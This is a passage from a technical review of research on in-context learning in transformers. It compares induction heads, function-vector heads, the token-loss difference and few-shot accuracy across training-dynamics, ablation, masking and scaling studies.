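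How serious this is depends on the model. In seven of Yin and Steinhardt's models, the two top groups didn't overlap, so exclusion could only spare heads further down the induction ranking. In the other five, it spared some of the strongest induction heads.

Exclusion is a sensible way to test whether a model needs heads that do induction but have little FV effect, but it can't show that induction plays no part in the heads that have both properties. Testing that would require disabling a head's matching and copying while leaving its other functions intact. Crosbie and Shutova's blocking experiment comes closer to this, but it didn't separate induction from the FV effect either.

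The choice of tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. Crosbie and Shutova found some of their largest effects with the arbitrary labels "Foo" and "Bar", for which a model can use the kind of lookup Gao and Gao traced. Most tasks in the other two studies instead require a familiar relation, such as a translation or a person's occupation. An average over these tasks could show little effect from disabling induction heads even if those heads were important for arbitrary labels. We can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks and how much from the overlap between heads, because the studies changed both at once.

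Another objection is that disabling FV heads may make the model worse at everything. In Kapl and colleagues' models, disabling them raised the loss on ordinary text even at early positions. Some of the fall in few-shot accuracy could therefore come from damage to the model's knowledge or its ability to write the answer, rather than from a failure to infer the task.

Comparing ten demonstrations with none, as Crosbie and Shutova did, would not fully settle this. The prompt "Egypt:" alone does not indicate that the answer should be a capital, so accuracy is low even before any heads are disabled and cannot fall much further. A better control would be a question with the same answer, such as "What is the capital of Egypt?" If disabling FV heads lowered accuracy on the list of examples but not on the question, that would be good evidence that these heads help the model infer a task from demonstrations.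 The random ablations control for the number of heads disabled, but random heads may be less useful for general prediction than FV heads.

Other parts of a model may also compensate for disabled heads. If several heads can do the same copying, disabling one may have no visible effect even though the model normally uses it. This problem is serious when researchers disable heads one at a time, but less so when they disable many together. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B had a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more. If other models are similar, disabling the top 20% should remove nearly all the strong induction heads, except those excluded from the ablation.

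The spared FV heads could partly compensate for the removed induction heads, since FV heads tend to have fairly high induction scores. Feed-forward layers, or heads that normally do something else, could also compensate. So the intact models may still use induction heads on these few-shot tasks, even though the experiments show that larger models can do the tasks about as well without most of their induction heads as without the same number of random heads.

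## Do the two measures rise together during training?

The token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy start to rise at about the same time, but few-shot accuracy then keeps rising for the rest of training, while the token-loss difference stays flat or falls. Researchers find out when a model gained each ability by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Disabling heads in a finished model shows only what the model relies on at the end of training.

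### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In the models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. For large models, this window comes perhaps 1 or 2% of the way through training. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never showed a comparable rise in the token-loss difference or in prefix-matching scores.

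They call this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. It also appears as a small bump in the overall training loss, the only time in training when the loss curve got steeper instead of flatter. The overall loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so a change visible there must affect many predictions.

Small models trained only on books went through the same change, so it doesn't depend on one dataset. Olsson and colleagues also found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain the timing. In the small models, though, the change came at about one to three billion tokens, and the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion, which overlaps with the start of that range.

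Induction heads and the jump may appear together because they have a common cause. The main alternative that Olsson and colleagues consider is that models learn at this point to combine heads from different layers. That would allow induction heads to form, but also other mechanisms that might produce part of the jump. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, most at twice the step number of the previous one.

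### Moving the jump

To go beyond coincidence, the team changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. An ordinary one-layer model can't form them because the key at each position contains no information about the preceding token. In the "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

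Here $\alpha$ is a number the model learns for each head, and $\sigma$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. In the text about Ada Wrzosek, the key at "Wrzosek" would also carry information about "Ada", so a single head could find the word that followed "Ada" without help from an earlier layer.

With this change, one-layer models did show the jump in the token-loss difference, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before. The one-layer result is evidence against the alternative explanation, because a one-layer model cannot combine heads from different layers. Being able to match on the previous token was enough to produce the jump. However, Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with only one or two layers, and they caution that larger models may also have other mechanisms.

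They also think the case for induction heads is stronger at the time of the jump than at the end of training. More than 75% of the final token-loss difference forms in that window, but induction heads may not be responsible for that whole share. The loss at both token 50 and token 500 keeps falling afterward while the score stays flat, and other mechanisms may produce those later improvements.

### Predicting when induction heads form

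The figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is specific to those training runs. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of sequences per update (the batch size, $B$) and the number of tokens per sequence (the context size, $C$). They recorded the point at which the highest prefix-matching score in the model began to climb. The number of training tokens at that point was approximately

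$$N \approx 573{,}000 \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}.$$

The formula's predictions of when induction heads start to form correlated at 0.986 with the observed values, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference to the timing. According to the formula, doubling the batch size means the model needs about 55% more tokens but about 23% fewer updates before the heads start to form.

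For the Pythia models, which were trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step, the formula puts the start of the climb at about 0.8 billion tokens, or roughly step 400. Strong induction heads should therefore appear somewhat later. The formula predicts only the heads' attention, not few-shot task performance.

### Few-shot accuracy keeps rising

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each of the seven Pythia models, which trained for 143,000 steps of about two million tokens. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, which agrees reasonably well with the formula. Their average score rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly. FV heads appeared much later, at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens), and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as induction heads appeared and, like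 the FV heads' scores, kept improving until the end.

So few-shot accuracy starts rising early, like the induction heads, and keeps rising for a long time, like the FV heads. In Olsson and colleagues' models, by contrast, the token-loss difference had almost finished changing by the end of the phase change. This comparison uses results from different models because Yin and Steinhardt did not plot the token-loss difference over training.

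Kapl and colleagues tracked both measures in the same runs. In their models of up to three billion parameters, few-shot performance rose during training while the token-loss difference declined. FV heads again emerged later than induction heads. These runs are the most direct evidence that the two measures can move in opposite directions, although the team trained each model only once. They saved most checkpoints of the largest models 2,000 steps (nearly five billion tokens) apart, so they could not see the first jump.

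Kapl and colleagues explain that the score fell because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones, so the decline doesn't mean that the models got worse at using late context. For example, if the loss at token 50 falls from 3.2 to 2.9 nats and the loss at token 500 falls from 2.7 to 2.5, the model has improved at both positions, but its score has dropped from 0.5 to 0.4. It is unclear why the score fell in these models but stayed flat in the earlier ones. The two teams used different training data and test texts, and either could matter.

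In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy was already rising between steps 1,000 and 16,000, when FV heads were still weak. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may have contributed to this initial rise and FV heads to the later improvement. That is plausible, but they ablated heads only in fully trained models. Disabling each kind of head at, say, step 4,000 would be a good test. If the suggestion is right, removing induction heads should lower few-shot accuracy much more at that step than at the end of training.

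### Format first, then the pattern

Few-shot accuracy combines several skills, and models don't learn them all at once. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a model with about a billion parameters and distinguished three levels of in-context learning. They tested the upper two with prompts such as "apple, January: 0" and "April, orange: 1", where the label depends on the order of the categories. The model had to answer with one token.

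| Level | What the model has to do | When it emerged |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reduction | Predict later tokens better than the first 50 | From the start of training |
| Format compliance | Answer with a number | About 1.6 billion tokens |
| Pattern discovery | Answer with the correct number | About 4 billion tokens |

Harder tasks took longer at both upper levels. With nine classes instead of two, the model began to pick up the format at about three billion tokens. It typically began to get better at judging whether two words had a certain relation, such as verb and object, at about eight billion. Accuracy levelled off after about 40 billion tokens, and the model did not fully learn the pattern even with 100 demonstrations.

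The order of the upper two levels is partly built into the test, because a model can't give the correct number without giving a number. The delay between them is more informative. With 20 demonstrations, after about four billion training tokens, the model almost always got the format right but was only starting to get the labels right. An early rise in few-shot accuracy may therefore reflect the model learning the answer format.

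Loss reduction began immediately in this model, with no sign of a phase change. This may be because Ren and colleagues compared the loss on later tokens with the average loss on the first 50. Their measure therefore includes the drop in loss over the first few tokens, which the usual token-loss difference leaves out. Models achieve some of that drop even very early in training.

### Copying also keeps improving

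Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, found that even literal copying was incomplete when the token-loss difference leveled off. They trained models with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. Each test prompt contained 50 short sequences of random tokens, then repeated the first 12 tokens of one sequence, and the model had to produce the remaining six.

The token-loss difference levelled off at 0.5 nats after about 1.85 billion training tokens, but accuracy on the copying test stayed low until 10 billion tokens and rose sharply at about 15 billion. Lv and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Induction heads continued to develop, first in the shallow layers and then in deeper ones.

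The surge may look more sudden than the underlying change because an answer counts only if the model copies the whole ending. If the model has an independent 70% chance of copying each of six tokens correctly, it gets the whole ending right only 12% of the time. At 95% per token, this rises to 74%. Still, the test shows that the token-loss difference can level off long before a model copies reliably. Ordinary text may rarely require a model to pick out one random string among fifty, so getting better at this would hardly affect that difference.

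These results are somewhat at odds with Aoyama and colleagues' formula. Lv and colleagues found that models trained with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 all needed about 38,000 updates to develop basic copying. Under the formula, the smallest batch would need about 1.7 times as many updates as the largest. But the formula predicts when heads begin to match prefixes, and accurate copying on a hard test may follow a different rule. Lv and colleagues did not test few-shot tasks, because their models were too small to perform them reliably.

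### When copying gives the wrong answer

Some abilities appear hundreds of billions of tokens after the phase change. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying the nearest example leads to a wrong answer. The prompt defines an ending for each of four properties, with one made-up word to illustrate each. It then shows three of the four combinations:

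> small: -il, big: -or, one: -um, many: -nak
>
> small one gib = gib-il-um, small many vok = vok-il-nak, big one zud = zud-or-um, big many wug = ?

The correct answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that reuses the endings of the closest example, "big one zud", will output "wug-or-um". The endings change in every prompt, so the model can't have memorised them.

The team blocked attention from the answer position to particular tokens to find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer. Early in the training of the open model OLMo-2-7B, blocking the misleading ending "-um" had a larger effect than blocking the word "many" in the question. This reversed somewhere between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, but the model still picked the correct answer from four options less often than chance, because it often chose the copied one. Its accuracy passed chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and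 it began to write the correct form without being given options at about 3.6 trillion.

The model could recover each ending and reproduce the combinations in the prompt long before it could combine endings correctly, so its use of the prompt changed well before the change appeared in its accuracy. Not every model follows this order. Of sixteen series of checkpoints, Yang and colleagues found four that ended clearly above chance and one that partly succeeded. OLMo-3-7B and Comma met every criterion for the same order, but in another OLMo model the controlling part of the prompt switched back and forth.

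Progress can also reverse later in training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that checkpoints of the OLMo 3 and Apertus models alternate between repeating patterns from the prompt and learning from it in context, even though results on common datasets remain stable. On the paper's tests, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model generalised better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. A smooth curve through a few checkpoints, or an average over many tasks, could hide such reversals.

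### Do induction heads turn into FV heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads. Many heads that ended up as strong FV heads had induction scores early in training comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores later declined while their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no change in the other direction, as the heads that ended training as top induction heads had low FV scores throughout.

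The timing partly explains why the change went only one way. Induction scores had already levelled off when FV scores began to rise, so a head had little opportunity to become an FV head first and an induction head later. The early induction scores of future FV heads are more informative, because those heads could have started with no special role.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. They favour the one in which some heads first learn induction, a simple matching and copying rule, then replace it with the FV mechanism because that works better on few-shot tasks. This fits the one-way change from induction to FV, and the appearance of FV heads later in training and in slightly deeper layers. It also fits the ablations, where removing induction heads with low FV scores hardly affected few-shot accuracy.

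But some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not every FV head has to go through an induction stage. Dedicated induction heads also remain important for the token-loss difference in the finished models, so FV heads have not replaced them at predicting ordinary text.

The other conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with a further mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because its attention is split between the two mechanisms, even though it still performs induction. This would explain why the two scores correlate. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing FV heads without significant induction scores still hurts performance a lot, which is hard to explain if FV heads need both mechanisms to be useful.

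That objection is weaker than it seems, because the ablation spared only the top 2% of heads by induction score, so many of the FV heads it removed may also have done some induction.

A falling induction score is also ambiguous, because the test uses random tokens. A head that starts to match words by meaning or class could score lower while still finding a match and copying what goes with it. Gao and Gao's heads for looking up invented labels work roughly like this. Ren and colleagues observed that the copying scores of some heads began to fall around the time pattern discovery emerged. They suggest that direct copying sometimes causes wrong predictions. They also found that "semantic induction heads", which respond to one word by promoting a related one, mainly formed around then. These findings are correlations and fit either conjecture.

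Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects FV heads. If FV heads then failed to form, that would show that they depend on induction, but both conjectures predict this. Suppressing induction only after FV heads have formed would better distinguish the conjectures. Few-shot accuracy should fall if FV heads still use induction, and survive if they needed it only to form.

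## Which measure moves when training discourages or encourages copying?

Discouraging copying during training eliminates the usual difference in loss between earlier and later tokens, but few-shot accuracy on abstractive tasks stays about the same. Extra training on copying has not consistently improved few-shot accuracy.

Timing alone can't show whether few-shot ability depends on induction heads, because two abilities can appear together when both depend on some third development. Ablating the heads in a finished model can't show this either, since a model may need induction heads to learn an ability that it later performs without them. If an experimenter keeps strong induction heads from forming and few-shot ability still develops on schedule, it didn't depend on them. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, but they tracked only the difference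 in loss between early and late tokens.

### Taking away the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress induction heads directly. Penalising their attention pattern didn't stop the copying. In a model with 160 million parameters, they also reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3. The heads grew back, and the model ended up with about three times as many as a normal one. So they changed what training rewards instead, and published that work at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing.

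Their method, called Hapax, ignores the loss wherever the model could have predicted the token by copying. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the set of ignored positions is

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{j-1}, x_j) = (x_{i-1}, x_i) \text{ for some earlier } i \,\}.$$

Training then minimises the average loss over all the other positions. The model still reads the ignored tokens as context.

In the text "Ada Wrzosek paid. Then Ada Wrzosek left. Ada laughed", with each word as one token, the rule ignores the second "Wrzosek" because the pair "Ada Wrzosek" has appeared before. It doesn't ignore the second "Ada", which follows the new word "Then", or "laughed", which has never followed "Ada".

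At "laughed", copying would predict "Wrzosek" and be wrong. In general, if the current token has appeared before and the next position counts towards the loss, the next token must differ from every token that followed the current one earlier. The rule therefore trains the model only on cases where copying fails, which penalizes copying rather than just leaving it unrewarded. Consistent with this, the model got worse at continuing repeated passages of ordinary text as training went on.

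Şahin and colleagues trained a normal and a masked model, each with one billion parameters, from the same random weights and on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The rule ignored 31.7% of those tokens. They also trained a stricter version that treats similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space, as equal. That version ignored 52.5%.

In the copying test, the models received 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and had to predict the 25th. At the end of training, the masked model's accuracy was 66% below the normal model's, and the stricter version's was 89% below.

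A control run shows that the choice of positions mattered. It ignored the same number of positions, chosen at random, for the first 5,000 steps. At that point the normal model copied correctly 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the masked model 13.3%. The masked model's accuracy was then 86% below the normal model's, compared with 66% at the end, so the masked model probably learned some copying later despite the masking.

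Prefix matching was also weaker in the masked model. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 0.8 at some point in training, mostly in a sudden early spike. Only one head did in the masked model, after about 1,800 steps. Six of the masked model's ten highest-scoring heads made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two in the normal model.

### Few-shot accuracy with less copying

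The team tested the models on 34 tasks they class as abstractive, with five demonstrations per prompt. The masked model averaged 19.5% and the normal model 20.6%.

These averages include answers that a model could have copied. For example, a task that asks which instrument a musician plays has only four possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the demonstrations by chance. Şahin and colleagues therefore also used target-excluded prompts, in which no demonstration has the correct answer. The masked model averaged 22.1% on these prompts, and the normal model averaged 15.1%.

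| Kind of task | Normal | Masked | Normal, target excluded | Masked, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
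| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The masked model's large deficit under ordinary prompts comes from the three sentence-level tasks: judging sentiment, sorting news by topic and answering multiple-choice questions. Without them, it leads the other model, about 20.4% to 18.8%.

Excluding the target introduces its own bias, though. In a sentiment task with two labels, leaving the correct one out of the prompt means that all five demonstrations carry the wrong label. The normal model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7% in this setting, much as in Liu's experiments with identical labels. The masked model has learned to avoid whatever followed the same punctuation earlier, which always rules out a wrong answer on target-excluded prompts. Its gain on these prompts, from 19.5% to 22.1%, may come partly from this avoidance rather than from a better ability to do the tasks.

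Ordinary prompts favour the model that copies, while target-excluded prompts favour the one that avoids copying. The fairest comparison is on tasks such as word forms and translation, where answers rarely repeat between examples, so excluding the target changes almost nothing. The masked model did better on both. It scored 78% on past tenses, against 55% for the normal model, and 77% on plurals, against 64%. On capitals it scored 42%, against 30%.

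Even here, the masked model may have done better by making fewer copying errors, such as answering "Athens" because that was the answer on an earlier line. But avoiding "Athens" is not enough to produce "Cairo", so the model must still have inferred the task.

One drop in the masked model's accuracy had nothing to do with repeated answers. The masked model converted whole words to capitals correctly 59% of the time, while the normal model did so 78% of the time with either kind of prompt. This task is close to copying, since the answer is the query in capitals.

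As expected, masking lowered accuracy on extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt. The masked model scored lower on all but one of the tasks with a significant difference. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 19% at choosing the first of three words, and from 72% to 20% at picking out a person's name from a sentence. Few-shot accuracy therefore depends partly on copying, which would look essential in an average over mostly extractive tasks but looks dispensable on most of the abstractive ones.

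The stricter version is harder to interpret. It averaged 10.9% on ordinary prompts and 12.8% on target-excluded ones, below the normal model on both. Şahin and colleagues point out that on target-excluded prompts it beat the normal model on 16 of the 26 tasks with significant differences, but it trailed by larger margins on the other ten. It also got no training signal from more than half of its tokens, including many that copying couldn't have predicted. Still, it named 29% of capitals correctly, about the same as the normal model, while hardly copying.

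### The token-loss difference with and without repeats

The usual measure, token-loss difference, gave very different results. In two further training runs per model, the normal model's difference rose to 0.45 nats by step 1,600 and then settled at 0.42. The masked model's stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then fell steadily below it, so its predictions were worse at token 500 than at token 50. Yet in the same runs, both models' accuracy on target-excluded prompts stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose together. The normal model's token-loss difference had peaked nearly three billion training tokens before that rise, and the masked model's accuracy rose without any such peak.

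A negative score doesn't mean that the masked model failed to use context. Later positions contain more repeats, and this model is bad at repeats. Here is an invented example in which 10% of tokens are copy-predictable at position 50 and 30% are at position 500:

| | Normal model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on copy-predictable tokens | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Loss on other tokens, position 50 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
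| Loss on other tokens, position 500 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Average loss at position 50 | 2.62 | 3.12 |
| Average loss at position 500 | 2.12 | 3.62 |
| Token-loss difference | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Context lowers both models' loss by 0.2 nats on every token that copying can't predict, so the whole gap between their scores comes from the repeats.

Şahin and colleagues propose computing the measure without them. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of test documents in which copying would correctly predict neither token 50 nor token 500. With $\ell_{d,i}$ as the loss on token $i$ of document $d$, the restricted token-loss difference is

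$$\Delta_{\mathcal{N}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{N}} \left(\ell_{d,50} - \ell_{d,500}\right).$$

On this version, the normal model showed no sudden jump, and the two models did not differ significantly. The masked model's loss on these tokens was somewhat lower at both positions. So in these models, the jump that Olsson and colleagues took as the start of in-context learning in general looks like the start of copying.

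Losing copying also raised the loss over all positions. At step 5,000, this loss was 2.67 nats for the normal model, 2.70 for the control with random masking and 3.76 for the masked model. Leaving out almost a third of the training signal at random therefore added only 0.03 nats, compared with 1.09 for leaving out the repeats.

The restricted measure is clearly better for testing whether a model gains from context in ways other than copying, but the tokens it includes are harder at later positions. At token 50, many common pairs such as "of the" are still new, but by token 500 most have already appeared, so the tokens that remain are unusually hard. This probably lowers the restricted score for every model, which makes its size hard to interpret. Comparing two models on the same texts avoids most of the problem.

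Şahin and colleagues suggest using the restricted score to track abstractive few-shot ability, but the evidence for that use is weaker. The score and abstractive accuracy both developed without a jump, in a handful of models. The score still averages over ordinary text, most of which contains no demonstrations, so a model might improve on it by getting better at following a document's topic. Showing that the score tracks few-shot learning would require measuring both across many models and checking that the two measures rank the models similarly.

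### What the masking experiment rules out

The result rules out the strong claim that a model must suddenly form many induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks from demonstrations. The masked model never formed them in this way, yet it learned the tasks at about the same time.

FV heads also appeared in the masked model, and removing them hurt abstractive accuracy more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Some induction heads may turn into FV heads in normal training, as Yin and Steinhardt conjectured, but FV heads can form without a full-strength induction stage.

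Weak induction could still play a role. The masked model kept some prefix matching, including one strong head, and could still copy random tokens some of the time. Part of this may be hard to remove. In one test, the team took an early layer's output carrying information about previous tokens from the normal model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and some of the heads that responded were among the top prefix-matching heads at the end of training. Random initial weights may therefore lean slightly towards induction. Training would also produce previous-token heads anyway, because they have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word.

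The experiment also doesn't show that normal models do these tasks without induction, since a model that can't rely on copying may learn another way. In a further ablation, disabling just the two strongest previous-token heads brought the normal model's few-shot accuracy close to zero, but the masked model lost less and the stricter version less still. Previous-token heads do more than feed induction heads, so this doesn't prove that the normal model was using induction. It does suggest that the normal and masked models reach similar accuracy by partly different means.

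Another gap is that none of the 34 tasks used invented labels like "foo" and "bar". Gao and Gao found that models handle such tasks by looking up a label stored earlier in the prompt. The masking rule would discourage this lookup, because the arrow-label pair has already appeared by the time the lookup is useful. The masked model would therefore probably do badly on those tasks. If so, the conclusion that few-shot learning survives the loss of copying would apply mainly to tasks the model can recall from training.

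The absolute scores are low, as expected for models of this size and training length. Both models translated Polish words correctly only about 2% of the time, so several of the 34 comparisons carry little information. The main results come from one run per condition. The two extra runs, on different hardware and with different numerical precision, showed the same patterns in the token-loss difference, prefix matching and the timing of the rise in few-shot accuracy.

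One larger pair of models had 2.8 billion parameters and 52.4 billion training tokens. On ordinary prompts, the masked model scored 25.2% and the normal model 23.0%. With the target excluded, they scored 30.3% and 18.4%. The masked model scored 87% on target-excluded sentiment prompts, which fits the suspicion that much of its lead with the target excluded comes from avoiding the one label shown. Its lead on ordinary prompts is better evidence that the result holds at this size.

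### Turning repeated text up or down

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) both raised and lowered the importance of repeated text. Their model had three million parameters and two attention-only layers. For each token in a large sample of the training text, they estimated how giving it more weight would affect each of the model's 16 heads. One pattern in these estimates separated tokens that complete a repeated sequence from the rest. The tokens it picked out most strongly included rare biological terms, but only from their second appearance in a text.

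Wang and Murfet then retrained the model with the loss on those tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, using four random seeds for each setting. A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed sooner and ended with higher prefix-matching scores. Models with a weight of 1 had one or sometimes two induction heads, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

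This supports the masking result, because a different way of choosing the tokens had the same effect on the heads. A weight of zero also changed how the heads responded to numbers and word endings, so the intervention wasn't perfectly targeted. Wang and Murfet report no few-shot tests, and a two-layer model this small would be poorly suited to them. But the method can strengthen induction heads using natural text alone, so repeating it in a billion-parameter model would be a good test of whether more induction improves few-shot ability.

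### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, ran the closest experiment to that test so far. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short copying exercises. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models got exercises that repeated the tokens in reverse order, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size used the same amount of compute.

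In the two smaller sizes, induction heads first appeared closer to the input than in the models trained on ordinary text alone, by about three layers at 0.13 billion parameters and two at 0.5 billion. Sabry and Belz examined only finished models, so they can't say whether the heads also formed sooner in training. At one billion parameters, the heads were closer to the input in the model trained on ordinary text alone.

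More exercises didn't always produce more induction heads either. In the smallest model, ordinary training produced two heads with scores above 0.5. Forward-copying exercises raised that number to three when they initially came before a quarter or half of the texts, but lowered it to one when they came before every text.

Few-shot accuracy didn't improve consistently. On 14 standard benchmarks, averages ranged from 21.9% to 24.3%. The table shows average accuracy on 19 simpler tasks with ten demonstrations.

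| Parameters | Ordinary text only | With forward copying | With backward copying | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 billion | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 1 billion | 20.0 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

Ten of these 19 tasks are extractive, such as choosing the first word in a list, so extra practice at copying should have helped. But when choosing the first word from lists of three, the largest model scored 69% without the exercises and 52% with forward copying.

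The copying exercises may have lowered few-shot accuracy simply by displacing natural text, which Sabry and Belz acknowledge as a possible cause. The models with forward-copying exercises were worse at predicting ordinary text, by about 0.17 nats per token in the smallest size and 0.06 in the largest. The results don't show that stronger induction heads harm few-shot learning, because at one billion parameters the exercises didn't clearly strengthen the heads, and backward copying lowered accuracy as much as forward copying. Sabry and Belz did not report the token-loss difference, so we don't know whether the exercises raised it.

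Sabry and Belz's ablations seem to show that induction heads contribute to few-shot performance. They disabled the head with the highest induction score in every layer. In the one-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text, this lowered few-shot accuracy by a relative 19.5% (about four percentage points), compared with 4% when they disabled the same number of random heads. In the model also trained on forward-copying exercises, the drop was 14.5%, compared with 2.6% for random heads. The researchers infer that ordinary training makes a model depend more on its induction heads, and that the exercises produce heads that are easier to detect but less necessary.

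The larger drops are consistent across model sizes, but the comparison has weaknesses. Disabling random heads in the smallest model raised its accuracy by 17%, so chance effects there are almost as large as the effect of interest. Also, because one head was chosen from every layer, many of the chosen heads barely copy. Only 12 of the 30 heads disabled in the largest ordinary model had a positive copying score, and only six did in its forward-copying counterpart. The ordinary model may have lost more accuracy simply because it lost more working induction heads.

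Sabry and Belz chose which heads to ablate by induction score alone, without sparing those that also ranked high as FV heads. In Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, sparing those heads removed most of the damage. It might not here, because more than half of the tasks ask for a word already in the prompt. Repeating the ablation with FV heads spared, and scoring extractive and abstractive tasks separately, would show how much of the drop comes from the loss of copying.

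## How do the two measures change with model size, training data and architecture?

Few-shot accuracy usually rises with model size, while the difference in loss between earlier and later tokens hardly changes. Training data and architecture also matter, because two models with nearly the same loss can differ widely in how they use demonstrations or reproduce text.

### The same 0.4 nats at every size

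Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference in small models with as few as two layers and in six larger models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. After the phase change, it was about 0.4 nats in all of them. Most abilities improve with size, and they listed this result among their unexplained curiosities. Later results loosely fit the pattern, though they were measured on different texts. The difference settled at about 0.5 nats in Lv and colleagues' models with 162 million parameters and about 0.4 in Şahin and colleagues' model with one billion.

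The larger models still predicted tokens better at every position. They gained most of this lead within the first ten tokens, and after that, models of all sizes lowered their loss by a roughly fixed amount. A measure that starts at token 50 can't detect a lead that a model already has by token 10, as these invented losses show:

| | Token 1 | Token 10 | Token 50 | Token 500 | Fall from 50 to 500 | Fall from 1 to 500 |
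|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Large model | 7.5 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

Both models have the same loss on the first token because there is no context yet. From there, the large model's loss falls 0.7 nats more than the small model's. So if any fall in loss with context counts as in-context learning, the large model is better at it, even though both models have the same token-loss difference.

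Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models know more about the world and so need less information from the text, which means their early lead probably doesn't come only from using context better. To predict "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", for example, a model needs to use those words and to have learned where the tower is. A model that hasn't learned this needs the text to mention Paris first. This difference in knowledge may also explain why small models gained very slightly more per token than large ones around token 100. Olsson and colleagues think the small models were picking up easy clues that the large ones had already used.

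They also reply that the same drop is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss. In the table, 0.4 nats is 11% of the small model's loss at token 50 and 14% of the large model's. This would fit the earlier finding that loss falls by a larger percentage per doubling of context in larger models. The reply makes the constant score less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the greater skill and the greater difficulty should cancel so closely, which Olsson and colleagues also still found mysterious.

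### Few-shot performance grows with size

Brown and colleagues' few-shot results improved with model size across eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Performance without demonstrations improved more slowly, so larger models gained more from the demonstrations.

The two trends are compatible because few-shot accuracy depends on a few answer tokens, while the token-loss difference averages over ordinary text, most of which contains nothing like a list of worked examples. Few-shot accuracy also depends more on FV heads in larger models, according to Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, and those heads affect the token-loss difference less than induction heads do.

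Wei and colleagues (2023) studied how model size changes few-shot learning in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, separating what a model already knows from what it learns from the prompt. They tested five model families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, usually with 16 demonstrations per class. When they replaced natural labels with "Foo" and "Bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. Additional demonstrations also helped large models more. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it with 540 billion.

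### Following flipped labels

Wei and colleagues also reversed the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive", but still scored answers against the true labels. On a two-label task, a model that ignores the reversal keeps its usual accuracy, one that guesses gets 50%, and one that follows the reversal perfectly gets 0%.

Accuracy changed little in small models, but it fell to as low as 31% in the largest PaLM model and from 90.3% to 22.5% in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale.

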